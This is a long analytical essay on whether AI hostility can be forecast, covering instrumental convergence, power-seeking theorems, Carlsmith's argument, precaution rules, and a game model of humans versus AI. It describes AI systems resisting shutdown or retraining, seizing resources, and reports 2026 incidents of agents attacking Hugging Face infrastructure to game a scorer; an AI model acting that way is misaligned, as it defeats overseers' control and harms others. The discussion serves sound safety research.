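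Hostility is also harder to learn about than marbles, because motives are hidden. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, studied learning when we can observe only a sign of what interests us, as a doctor sees a test result and not the illness itself. Suppose a reviewer labels each act as hostile or not, with a one-in-a-million chance of error in either direction. In Walley's model, the range for the next act then stays at 0 to 1, however many acts the reviewer labels. Some committee members began almost certain that every act is hostile, so they take a thousand acts labelled harmless to be a thousand mistakes in a row. That is extremely improbable but possible, and for any record, some member began certain enough to believe that all the harmless labels are mistakes.

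The table therefore also depends on every act being labelled correctly. No single act can remove this problem by ruling out hostility, because a patient enemy can do anything that a friend can. Piatti and colleagues instead recommend starting with slightly stronger assumptions. A forecaster might assume, for example, that hostile minds are not so common, or so good at pretending, that a thousand helpful acts would be no evidence against hostility. This assumption is mild, but someone who insists on knowing nothing about non-human minds can't make it.

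### Which cases to count

When a mind has no track record, a forecaster can estimate the probability of hostility by counting similar cases. But AI resembles many kinds of things in some respect, so the estimate depends on which ones the forecaster counts. If AI is grouped with machines, the probability is close to zero, because machines have killed many people but had no intent to harm them. If it is grouped with animals, the probability is still low, because most wild animals avoid people when they can.

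People who fear AI more often have conquerors in mind, such as the Spanish in Mexico and Peru. This comparison gives a very high probability of harm, though the harm came largely from a desire for gold, land and labour, and less from hatred. But the conquistadors were human, so anyone who predicts AI's conduct from theirs has given up (A) by using human experience as a guide to a non-human mind. Imagined aliens are not human, but their authors decided how hostile they would be.

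Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it affects ordinary forecasts too. A fifty-year-old who smokes and runs marathons belongs both to a group that tends to die early and to one that doesn't. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem affects all the main accounts of probability, and that we should treat probabilities as conditional from the start. On this view, the probability that an AI will be hostile always depends on what we take as given, such as that it is a machine or that it is more powerful than the people it meets. Two people who start from different facts can therefore reach figures a hundred times apart without either making an arithmetic mistake.

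A forecaster still has to choose a reference class. A narrow class, such as language models that the same company trained by similar methods, resembles the new system more closely than a broad one but contains fewer cases. Even within a narrow class, cases can differ widely, as Gray Swan's cheating rates for leading language models did. It seems best to start from the narrowest class with a decent record and widen the forecast's range to allow for known differences between that class and the new system.

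Forecasters can also check a reference class against what they already know. The conquistadors are a poor guide to the AI systems people use now, so they are not a good guide to AI systems in general. They may become a good guide when AI is more powerful, but the argument for that depends on AI's power and goals, not on our ignorance.

### Why hostility comes to mind first

If ignorance doesn't favour hostility, something else must explain why so many people think of it first, and one explanation is that they get their examples from fiction. Olivier mentions that Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, told a court that humanity may be heading toward a "Terminator situation". Musk may have good reasons to worry, but the film is not one of them, because writers choose characters for the events they bring about in the story. Suppose that only one in a hundred of the minds a writer could imagine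 is hostile, but that a hostile one is 50 times as likely to end up in a film. Then about a third of the minds on screen (50 out of 149) would be hostile.

People are also more inclined to credit gadgets with a mind of their own when the gadgets behave unpredictably, as Adam Waytz and colleagues found in experiments published in 2010. If the same happens with AI, being unable to predict it would make people suspect that it has intentions, but not that those intentions are bad. Whether they suspect bad intentions may depend on the person. In a 1980 experiment by the psychologist Kenneth Dodge, boys learned that another boy had spoiled a puzzle they were working on. When it was unclear whether he had meant to, boys with a reputation for aggression reacted as though he had, and the others reacted as though it was an accident. Both groups had the same facts, so the difference came from what the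 boys expected of other people.

Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle about betting may come closest to (B). An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which makes sense if they think there are fewer than 30 blue marbles. But the same people would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which makes sense only if they think there are more than 30. They avoid the unknown odds both times, as if somebody had arranged the marbles to make them lose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some experiments suggest that this pattern is rarer than researchers used to think.

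Two economists, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, explain the aversion to unknown odds as a habit from ordinary life, where a person who offers us a bet usually knows something we don't, so it is sensible to treat unknown odds as bad odds. Someone who feels the same way about an unfamiliar mind is treating it as an opponent who has rigged the odds. That is an assumption about what the mind wants, and unpredictability cannot justify it.

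## Predicting harm from an agent's goals

The strongest argument for expecting harm from AI rests on the guess that a powerful AI would want resources and continued existence, because they would help it achieve almost any goal. We can make this guess without knowing the AI's final goals. Similarly, a stranger who sees a man studying a departures board can't tell where he is going, but she can be fairly sure that he would rather not lose his wallet, because money will help him wherever he goes.

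### Useful for almost any purpose

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from damage, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

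*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), an article from Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems, describes a robot that wants only to play and win games of chess. It can't win if somebody unplugs it, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. If it believes that its roboticist will keep trying, it has a reason to stop him permanently, and nothing in its goal counts against killing him.

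The robot is indifferent to the roboticist in the strict sense that it gives his welfare no weight. If it became convinced that he would not unplug it, it would lose this reason to hurt him, whereas an enemy would still want to.

Bostrom divided the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence might want nothing except to calculate the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would still have reasons to pursue the same means, which he lists as self-preservation, keeping their present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. A machine that calculates pi could therefore have reason to harm people, because they might threaten it and are made of matter it could use.

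Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People fill in their tax returns because doing so helps with most of what they want, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it. He also lists exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust its promises, and one with poor technology or strong competitors might find that acquiring extra resources isn't worthwhile. But even an agent with a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it has made 32, as long as checking doesn't interfere with anything it cares about.

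The symmetry argument, which pairs every possible enemy with an equally likely friend, shows that ignorance gives us no reason to expect hatred. But an agent that feels neither hatred nor affection may still need the land and electricity that people need. Some indifferent agents would treat people well because people were useful to them. Bostrom accepts that this could happen, but warns that such an agent would turn on people as soon as it expected to do better without them.

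### Counting end states

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave part of this argument a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. To illustrate the idea, suppose a robot stands in a corridor with two doors. The first door leads to a switch that turns the robot off for good. The second leads to a hall that opens onto a kitchen, a library and a garden, and the robot will stay forever in whichever of these three it enters.

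There are four end states: off, kitchen, library and garden. Suppose we know nothing about the robot's goal, so we draw a value for each end state at random, independently and in the same way. Each then has a 1/4 chance of getting the highest value. The robot opens the first door only if being off comes top, so the probability that it opens the second is

3 / (1 + 3) = 3/4.

With 99 rooms behind the second door, the probability would be 99%.

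The theorem covers the rearrangements of any goal, so it doesn't depend on drawing goals at random. For example, a goal might give the four end states the values 4, 3, 2 and 1. Of the 24 ways to rearrange these values, 18 put the 4 on one of the rooms. Turner and colleagues prove that, in many environments more complicated than this one, at least as many rearrangements of any goal favour keeping options open as favour closing them. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads straight to a single end state, while staying alive keeps thousands within reach. Most goals therefore favour staying alive, including goals that have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

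The result relies on several assumptions:

- The agent always finds the best way to pursue its goal, in a world with a finite number of states.
- It cares about the long run. A robot that cared only about its next step would compare being off with standing in the hall, and would be equally likely to prefer either.
- Every rearrangement of a goal counts equally.

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed the first assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which extends the result to many suboptimal ways of making decisions.

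The corridor example also includes no people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that plan far ahead will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they say they don't yet understand formally whether, when or why seeking power in their sense takes power away from others.

### The dispute over counting

The third assumption is the most controversial. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which can be applied to the robot in the corridor. Suppose its engineers replace the off switch with nine harmless dreams, each lasting forever. In one the robot counts sheep, in another goats, and so on. Nine of the twelve end states are now dreams, so three quarters of randomly drawn goals favour the first door.

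Counting end states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, because the count depends on how we divide up the cases. Three rooms outnumber one off switch, so counting predicts that an agent will avoid the switch. But if developers offered it enough dreams, each much the same as being off, counting would predict that even a dangerous AI would become harmless. If we reject that prediction because any sensible agent would see how similar the dreams are to being off, we can't rely on counting the three rooms against the one switch either. The principle of indifference ran into the same difficulty.

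A defender of the counting argument can reply that the difference between a kitchen and a library matters for many goals, while the difference between sheep and goats in a dream does not. This is plausible, but it relies on knowing what goals are likely to be about, and counting was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

Belrose and Pope, who wrote the parody about networks that memorise their examples, object that counting leaves out the effects of training. Thorstad makes a similar point about people. There are far more crimes a person could commit than good deeds she could do instead, but this hardly makes her more likely to become a criminal. Neither a person's upbringing nor an AI's training picks values at random.

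There are at least two reasonable replies. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good goal, but say it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward bad kinds of power-seeking. Training also leaves some questions open. If nobody ever tried to switch the robot off while it was learning to clean, its rewards don't directly specify what it should do when somebody does. Counting may then be a fair way to describe our uncertainty about what training left open.

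The other reply is that the parody may support the conclusion it was meant to undermine. Networks turned out not to memorise because training tends to find general rules that work in new cases. "Keep running until the task is done" is a general rule, and it would earn rewards on many tasks. If training favours such rules, it could produce an agent that resists being switched off, even if nobody draws its goals at random. Researchers can test this claim about training, and the three-quarters figure in the example is a reason to do so rather than a forecast of the result.

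### What a random goal makes likely

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow grants the assumption that Belrose and Pope reject. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what she would probably do if she were perfectly rational.

In a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to choose either. Suppose she can seize a power station or leave it alone. She may want what the electricity would give her, but she may equally want a world in which she didn't seize anything, because Gallow lets her care about how a result comes about as well as the result itself. Even an agent that wants only to calculate pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to take people's atoms.

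One of the three biases Gallow finds is that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In an example with three acts, she chooses the most predictable one about 38% of the time and the least predictable about 29%. This bias doesn't obviously make her more likely to harm people, because the outcome of an attempt to wipe out humanity would depend on how people responded, which is hard to predict.

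Sia is also more likely to choose acts that give her more choices later, which fits the example of the robot and the two doors. But such acts can put her survival at risk. Suppose she can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Only one plan involves taking the safe option immediately, while many involve playing at least one round. All else being equal, a Sia who settles on a plan at the start and keeps to it is much more likely to play.

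Finally, Sia will often be more likely to keep her present desires than to change them. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that guarantees she will choose the first. If each of the three possible outcomes is equally likely to be the one she wants most, she will keep her desires two times out of three. This is the most worrying of the three biases, since people might want to switch her off to change what she wants. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, however, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

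An act can also be more likely than another and still be very unlikely. Asked for a number between one and a billion, people are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will probably say neither. Gallow concludes that the three biases at best weakly support Bostrom's fear that a superintelligence would bring catastrophe by default.

### From useful to worth taking

Bostrom argues that because resources would help most agents, most agents will probably pursue them. Gallow thinks this is a mistake. For example, a billion dollars would help Gallow with many things, but trying to become a billionaire would take too much time and would probably fail. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

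Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help agents with many different goals, that such agents will probably seek it, and that they will seek so much that humanity permanently loses control. Only the last would justify fears of human extinction, and it is by far the hardest to establish. For example, Thorstad would find money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) likewise objects that these scenarios involve an agent with one overriding goal, while evolved agents such as humans have many.

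These objections show that the argument needs a further premise, but that premise may be true. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he gives weight to the people he would hurt. Having many goals would not make an agent safer if none of them concerned people's welfare, as with an agent that wanted only to play chess, calculate pi and collect stamps.

Thorstad thinks that language models understand morality well enough to avoid the worst mistakes. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence trying to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is useful evidence that the model knows what is wrong, but a system can know that an act is wrong and do it anyway. For example, the OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in 2026 realised that it was unethical.

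Those agents also provide some evidence of instrumental convergence. Their assigned goal was to solve a set of exercises, but many also took an interest in shared infrastructure or passwords, which would help with almost any goal on a computer network. This supports Thorstad's second claim in one setting. It doesn't support the third, because nobody found the agents trying to take control of anything beyond what they thought would help them pass.

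### Strange drives pursued to the full

Yudkowsky and Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), start from how developers train AI rather than from a random draw of goals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out their argument in an essay of November 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic. In outline, the version that Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, gives is:

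1. Anything like current training will produce an AI with a tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to rewarded behaviour.
2. What such an AI would want most is a world that people would find almost worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI of this kind would be able to take over the world and get what it most wanted.
4. Therefore, if anyone builds a superintelligence with such methods, it will take over, and little that people value will survive.

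Small systems have already shown how the first premise could come true. Thorstad describes a program that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It also came to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He notes that this system was very simple, and thinks a model trained on most of human knowledge would be much less likely to make such a mistake.

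The second premise is harder to believe at first, but a slightly wrong goal can lead to a very bad world. A small error in what an agent wants can matter more the better the agent is at getting it. For example, training might give an assistant a desire for thanks instead of a desire to help. Nobody notices the difference while being helpful is the easiest way to get thanks. With unlimited power, though, the assistant could cover the planet with machines that print thank-you notes.

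Carlsmith doubts the first premise but does not reject it. Natural selection could not make people want to pass on as many genes as possible, because until recently nobody had the concept. A language model, by contrast, learns what honesty and helpfulness are from human writing before anyone rewards it for them. The persona selection model starts from the same point. A model could still understand honesty without caring about it. Carlsmith also complains that some people treat each incident of bad AI behaviour as evidence that the problem is hard, but ignore the times AI behaves well in unfamiliar situations. Even so, he thinks it quite plausible that present and future systems have strange motives.

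He accepts the second premise for an AI that pursues long-term aims as hard as possible. His main reply is that developers should not build such an AI. They need one that follows instructions safely, which depends mostly on whether it refuses opportunities to deceive people or seize power. Similarly, a bank clerk who doesn't steal can be trusted with the till even if she has terrible ideas about how to run the country.

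On this view, the motives behind the refusals need not be human. Image classifiers can make mistakes that no person would make, especially when a picture has been altered to fool them, and still be reliable enough to use. Similarly, an AI with strange motives would be safe if it behaved safely in every dangerous situation it met, even if it would do something bizarre in situations it never met.

Carlsmith does not claim that relying on an AI's refusals solves the problem. An AI that also has long-term aims might look for a harmful plan that its refusals don't quite cover, or pretend to have good motives during training. Its refusals would also have to work the first time they really mattered. Carlsmith grants that strange motives make these problems worse, because it is harder to predict how such motives apply to a new case. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that relying on refusals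 could work, but he still calls it extremely dangerous with an AI smarter than people.

The break-ins of 2026, which came after his essay, show why. The OpenAI agents refused some harmful options but not others, and a reminder of the rules lost much of its effect on Claude Mythos 5 within three steps. But these agents were trying to complete their assigned exercises, which fits Carlsmith's observation in 2025 that AI systems had mostly misbehaved for reasons people could understand, and had not yet done anything especially worrying in pursuit of a strange long-term goal.

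### Steady aims and senseless mistakes

An agent has to pursue its aims fairly consistently for any of these arguments to apply. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) asks whether AI systems fail in this steady way or because their behaviour doesn't consistently serve any goal. It splits the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the system is off on average, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. In the paper, "error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. The table applies these terms to three imaginary travel programs, each meant to spend exactly €500.

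| What the program spends | Bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always €50 too much | 50 | 0 | 2,500 | 0% |
| Half the time €70 too much, half the time €10 too much | 40 | 900 | 2,500 | 36% |
| Half the time €50 too much, half the time €50 too little | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 100% |

All three have the same total error. The first behaves as if it had a wrong aim, such as favouring an expensive airline, and a more powerful version might pursue that aim more effectively. The third has no steady aim, and its mistakes are more like industrial accidents.

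The paper takes its name from Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 "hot mess theory of intelligence", according to which more intelligent entities tend to behave more incoherently, in ways that are harder to describe by a single goal. In an artificial environment that the researchers built to check their findings, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew larger. If the same is true of future AI systems, Yudkowsky and Soares's picture of a superintelligence that pursues strange drives to the full becomes less likely, and we should expect more accidents.

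But bias can grow even when variance makes up a larger share of the error. Suppose that on a harder task the second travel program's total error rises to 10,000 and its error-incoherence to 64%. Its variance is now 6,400, so its squared bias is 3,600 and its bias is 60. The program has become more erratic and also overspends by more on average than before.

The attack on Hugging Face also looks coherent, with hundreds of agents working in the same direction, mostly to learn about the automated scorer. A system may be erratic on some tasks and single-minded on others, so forecasters would have to measure both kinds of failure for the tasks that matter to them.

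### What the argument has to predict

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains that we can be totally ignorant of an agent's final goals and still predict some of the means it will seek, if we can predict that it will be at least minimally rational about pursuing those goals. Bostrom adds that we can't foresee the particular acts by which a superintelligence would get those means, since it might think of plans that would never occur to us. The argument from goals therefore predicts an outcome, just as the club player predicts that the champion will win.

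To make that prediction, we have to expect the AI to have goals, to pursue them consistently and competently, and to care too little about people to avoid harming them. These are all predictions about how a non-human mind will behave. If Olivier were right that nobody can attach even a probability to AI's conduct, nobody could say that an AI would probably want resources or resist being switched off. People who believe that AI is wholly unpredictable therefore can't use this argument to show that it is dangerous.

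## Deciding how to act towards a mind that cannot be predicted

Most people who lock their front door at night don't expect a burglar, but they lock it because turning a key takes almost no effort and a burglary would do a lot of harm. People who build, use or regulate AI systems can reason in the same way, so they don't have to settle what a powerful AI would want before deciding how careful to be.

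Suppose that a precaution costs C and completely prevents a loss L, which would otherwise happen with probability p. Anyone who takes the precaution pays C for certain, while anyone who goes without it loses p × L on average. The precaution is worth taking when

p > C / L.

With C = 1 and L = 1,000, the precaution is justified whenever the probability of harm is above 0.1%. Someone who is 99.8% sure that an AI system will do no harm should still take it, because the remaining 0.2% is twice the threshold.

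The probability p covers the loss whatever its cause. A travel program could empty its owner's bank account out of hostility, while pursuing a goal unrelated to her, or by misreading a decimal point. A spending limit protects her in each case, so she can sensibly set one without believing (B).

Few precautions work perfectly. If a precaution removes only a share r of the risk, the threshold rises to C / (r × L), so in the same example a precaution that works a tenth of the time is justified only if the probability is above 1%. A forecaster who has only a range of probabilities can use the rule if the whole range lies on one side of the threshold. After 1,000 acts without hostility, Walley's model gave a range from 0% to 0.2%, which contains the 0.1% threshold, so the rule can't settle whether the risk of hostility alone justifies the precaution. After 10,000 such acts, the top of the range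 would be about 0.02%, below the threshold, so the precaution would have to be justified by the accidents or indifferent harm it prevents.

The rule becomes unhelpful when the possible loss is enormous. If L is a billion times C, a probability of one in a billion is enough to justify a precaution, and nobody can tell a danger that small from one that doesn't exist. The rule may then justify two conflicting precautions. Halting AI research might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also prevent a discovery that would have averted a different one. C therefore has to include whatever people give up by being careful.

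### When a precaution changes the danger

An umbrella doesn't affect the chance of rain, but an agent that notices a precaution may react to it. Let p₀ be the probability of the loss without the precaution and p₁ the probability with it. The precaution is then worth taking when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C.

If the loss L is 1,000 and the precaution provokes the other side, raising the probability of that loss from 0.2% to 0.5%, the average loss rises from 2 to 5. The precaution would then be a mistake even if it were free.

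*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes the dilemma that arises when the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, whatever it intends. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. By contrast, a householder who puts bars on her windows alarms only burglars.

Jervis uses Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of the stag hunt to show how mistrust can make a group fail at something all its members want. A group of hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at his post, and they would all rather eat stag than rabbit. But if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the rest get nothing. A hunter who doubts the others will therefore chase a rabbit himself, and if he voices his doubts, he gives them a reason to do the same.

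Leaders who don't understand the security dilemma tend to assume everyone knows their intentions are peaceful, so they take any objection as a sign of aggression. When a US senator asked about the treaty that founded NATO in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that only a guilty nation would think the treaty was aimed at it. Jervis warns that such leaders also believe they can "play it safe" by adding more weapons. An engineer who keeps trying to delete an AI agent could make a similar mistake if it resists, concluding that it is malicious when it is only trying to finish its task.

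People can also be too understanding. In the 1930s the British thought Hitler wanted only to settle limited grievances. Jervis says their policy was well designed to avoid needless conflict with a Germany that was content with things as they were, but that it "helped destroy Europe". Restraint works with a frightened opponent but can be disastrous with an aggressive one, so deciding whether to use it requires evidence about the opponent's goals.

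The dilemma is easier to escape when people can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and when defending is easier than attacking. In 1914 most European leaders wrongly believed that whoever attacked first would win quickly, so each side had a reason to hurry. Trenches and machine guns in fact favored defenders. Jervis remarks that if the armies had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's. He adds that a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does. Dividing a large deal into many small ones has a similar effect, because neither side can lose much at any one step.

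The travel program's spending limit is a defensive precaution. It protects the owner without taking away anything the program needs to book an ordinary trip. Threatening to delete the program whenever it behaves oddly could also protect her, but if the program cared about finishing its work, the threat would give it a reason to hide its mistakes.

### Two players who may strike first

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026) model the relationship between humans and AI as a game of this sort. They imagine an AI system that is roughly as capable as people, has somewhat different goals from its makers, and can anticipate what they will do. Under present law its owner may delete or retrain it at any time, and a company will usually want to replace it with a version that serves the company better, so the system has a reason to resist, as Omohundro's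 chess-playing robot did.

Each side can "attack" the other by trying to disable it permanently, or "ignore" it and pursue its own aims. Shutting the system down or retraining it counts as an attack by humans. The table gives the value of each outcome to each side.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

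If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked.

The players in the game fight because they want different things and each can predict what the other will do, not because they hate each other. This is a problem for (B), according to which we should expect conflict because we can't predict AI.

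Only the order of the numbers matters. Salib and Goldstein assume that an attacker can gain a lot, that fighting destroys some of the prize, that attacking is better than being attacked, and that war does the most damage when both sides attack. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought only 2,500, an AI that expected to be left alone would prefer to leave people alone too, and the game would be a stag hunt. They accept that other games are possible, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

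Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, since it already expects deletion. A legal right not to be deleted might help, but not reliably. Suppose the right limits the harm people can do, so that when they exploit an AI that obeys, the AI gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by attacking, and people do better by exploiting it than by ignoring it, so there is a kind of peace. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such right can work. People would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI. That would leave them with less than 3,000, so they would rather ignore it, and an AI that people ignore does best by attacking. The AI would also know that people could withdraw the right later.

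Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed, as companies can. An AI system could then, for example, earn computing time by designing a vaccine. A court can enforce a small bargain like this, but it could not enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, because no court would exist after the promise was broken. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a surprise attack.

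Trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. A side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking, which brings it 1,000, than by trading, which brings it nothing. Like Rousseau's hunters, each side has to decide whether it trusts the other. Suppose each chooses once, at the start, either to attack or to trade for as long as it can. The table shows how strongly a side can suspect the other of planning to attack before attacking becomes its own better choice.

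| Trades that both sides expect | Each side's total from peace | Trading is the better choice if the chance of an attack is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 91% |

In the middle row, for instance, if the chance of an attack is 50%, trading is worth 3,000 on average (half of 6,000), and so is attacking (half of 1,000 plus half of 5,000). When there is little to gain from peace, even a slight suspicion is enough to start a war. In such a game, believing (B) can make it true, since people who expect hostility will strike first, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to strike before they do.

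The model treats future trades as worth as much as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future trades would in general only mean that more of them are needed, but this is too optimistic. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, perhaps because the arrangement may break down, then all the trades together are worth no more than 3,000 (3 divided by 0.001). Attacking would then be the better choice however long the peace might last. The argument for peace therefore depends on trades being valuable and the future being secure. It also fails if both sides know which trade will be the last.

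Real trade has a mixed record of keeping the peace. Salib and Goldstein point to Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims once traded with each other, which have less religious conflict today. Jervis is more sceptical. He notes that economic ties didn't prevent the First World War, and that the United States was Japan's most important trading partner before the two countries fought.

Trade also protects people less as AI gets stronger. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect to end up with 40% of the resources on average, so both would accept any division that gives them more than that. If the AI had a 90% chance of winning and the war destroyed only 1%, it could expect about 89%, and it would accept peace only if people gave up nearly everything. An AI that could win without losing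 anything and needed nothing from people would have no reason to bargain. Salib and Goldstein argue that only an extremely powerful system would be in this position, since even an AI that is better than people at everything can gain by leaving them the less valuable work. They would also forbid AI systems to improve their own abilities without human oversight, so that trade doesn't make them so powerful that they no longer need it.

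The game treats all AI systems as one player. A reader of one of Carlsmith's essays objected that AIs may not unite against people, just as clever people don't band together against everyone else. The objection seems right for systems with different makers and aims, but copies of one system may unite, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Salib and Goldstein consider present AI systems too weak for the game to apply, because people can switch them off. They published this shortly before the break-ins of 2026, but the agents involved were not trying to escape from their owners.

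*From Conflict to Coexistence*, a 2025 essay that builds on an earlier version of this work, reported that almost no one else had formally modelled humans and advanced AI as opponents. It would be unwise to rely on the details of this model until researchers have compared several like it.

### Messages to extraterrestrials

Anyone who wants to send radio messages to other civilisations has no record of how the recipients behave. Nobody knows whether such beings exist or how they evolved. Astronomers have listened for signals for decades (SETI), but sending messages (METI) is much more controversial.

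*Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018) writes the value of sending a message as

U = p × M − C,

where p is the chance that somebody detects it, M is the average value of contact to humanity and C is the cost of sending. The trouble is that nobody can predict whether M is positive or negative. The paper calls the question undecidable, and turns to what policy people should adopt without an answer.

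If friendly and hostile listeners are equally likely, as the symmetry argument suggests for minds we know nothing about, the expected value of sending a message is zero only if a friend could do as much good as an enemy could do harm. A hostile civilisation might destroy everything people have, while a friendly one might help them end hunger and disease. Someone who thinks the possible loss is much greater than the possible gain has a reason not to send messages, even if she doesn't think enemies are more likely than friends.

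In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) sorted the possible outcomes of contact into beneficial, neutral and harmful ones. Extraterrestrials might share their knowledge, hide from us, or turn out to be too dull to keep listening to. They might also attack, bring a disease by accident, or destroy Earth to make better use of its resources. Baum and colleagues list more harmful scenarios than beneficial ones, but warn that this doesn't make harm likely, and they give no probabilities. The number of scenarios depends on how finely the writers divide them, which is also a problem for the principle of indifference.

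They expect any civilisation that people meet to be far more advanced, since humans have had radio for only about a century. They also give a reason for hope. A civilisation that keeps expanding as fast as it can may use up its resources and collapse, so the ones that survive may be those that learned restraint. But a civilisation could also survive by expanding at the fastest pace it can sustain, and it would probably destroy us if we got in its way.

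One scenario resembles the security dilemma. Extraterrestrials who care about every civilisation, including ours, might see how quickly humans are expanding and damaging their own planet. If they decided that we would later threaten others and could not change, they might destroy us before we became too strong. Baum and colleagues therefore suggest leaving evidence of rapid expansion or environmental damage out of any message. They advise against denying the damage, because the listeners may already have noticed it and would know we were lying. They also advise against describing human biology, which a hostile civilisation could use to design a weapon.

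According to *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020), opponents of sending messages to extraterrestrial civilisations have called it "reckless endangerment of all mankind" and would rather listen for decades or centuries first. *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging'* (2011) asks for a moratorium until there is an international consensus, and argues that listening carries no risk except culture shock. Doug Vakoch, who heads an organisation that promotes sending messages, replies that doing so is a way to test whether anyone will answer. He also says the search for signals relies on someone else being generous enough to send them. If every civilisation followed the cautious policy, there would be no messages to detect.

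A ban on messages might also do little to reduce the risk. *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (2012) argues that ordinary radio communication leaks into space and poses similar risks. Some researchers add that distant observers could detect life on Earth from the sunlight the planet reflects. If so, a ban would remove only a small share r of the risk, and the threshold C / (r × L) would be higher than it first appears.

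People make AI systems and can test them before release, which they can't do with extraterrestrials. But they can't simply wait and listen, because companies already sell AI systems to the public.

### Whether fear of AI is prejudice

Robin Hanson thinks much of the caution about AI is a moral failing. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he calls it "othering", which means marking out a group as dangerously different and uniting against it. He attributes this partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to a fear of change, which is made worse by how little we know about what future AI will be like.

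Hanson expects companies to compete to sell well-behaved AI, and to test it carefully because they are liable for the damage it does. He also thinks that law and social disapproval do more than kindness to stop people from robbing and killing each other. For example, working adults could kill all the pensioners and take their property, but one reason they don't is that another group might then do the same to them. He thinks AI systems that live under the same laws would have the same reasons to behave.

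In the Quillette essay, Hanson also warns that fear can itself be dangerous. If people enslave AI systems that resent it, the systems might revolt and cause great destruction. He argues that freeing them would cost little, because AI systems are easy to copy and competition would keep their wages close to the cost of running them. He thinks the main danger is that we might refuse them freedom out of fear.

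In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith takes the charge of “othering” AIs seriously but thinks it goes too far. As he reconstructs it, the charge is that people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more murderous and to want a worthless world. The argument depends on whether these expectations are false, because if both are, the extra fear is mere favouritism towards our own group.

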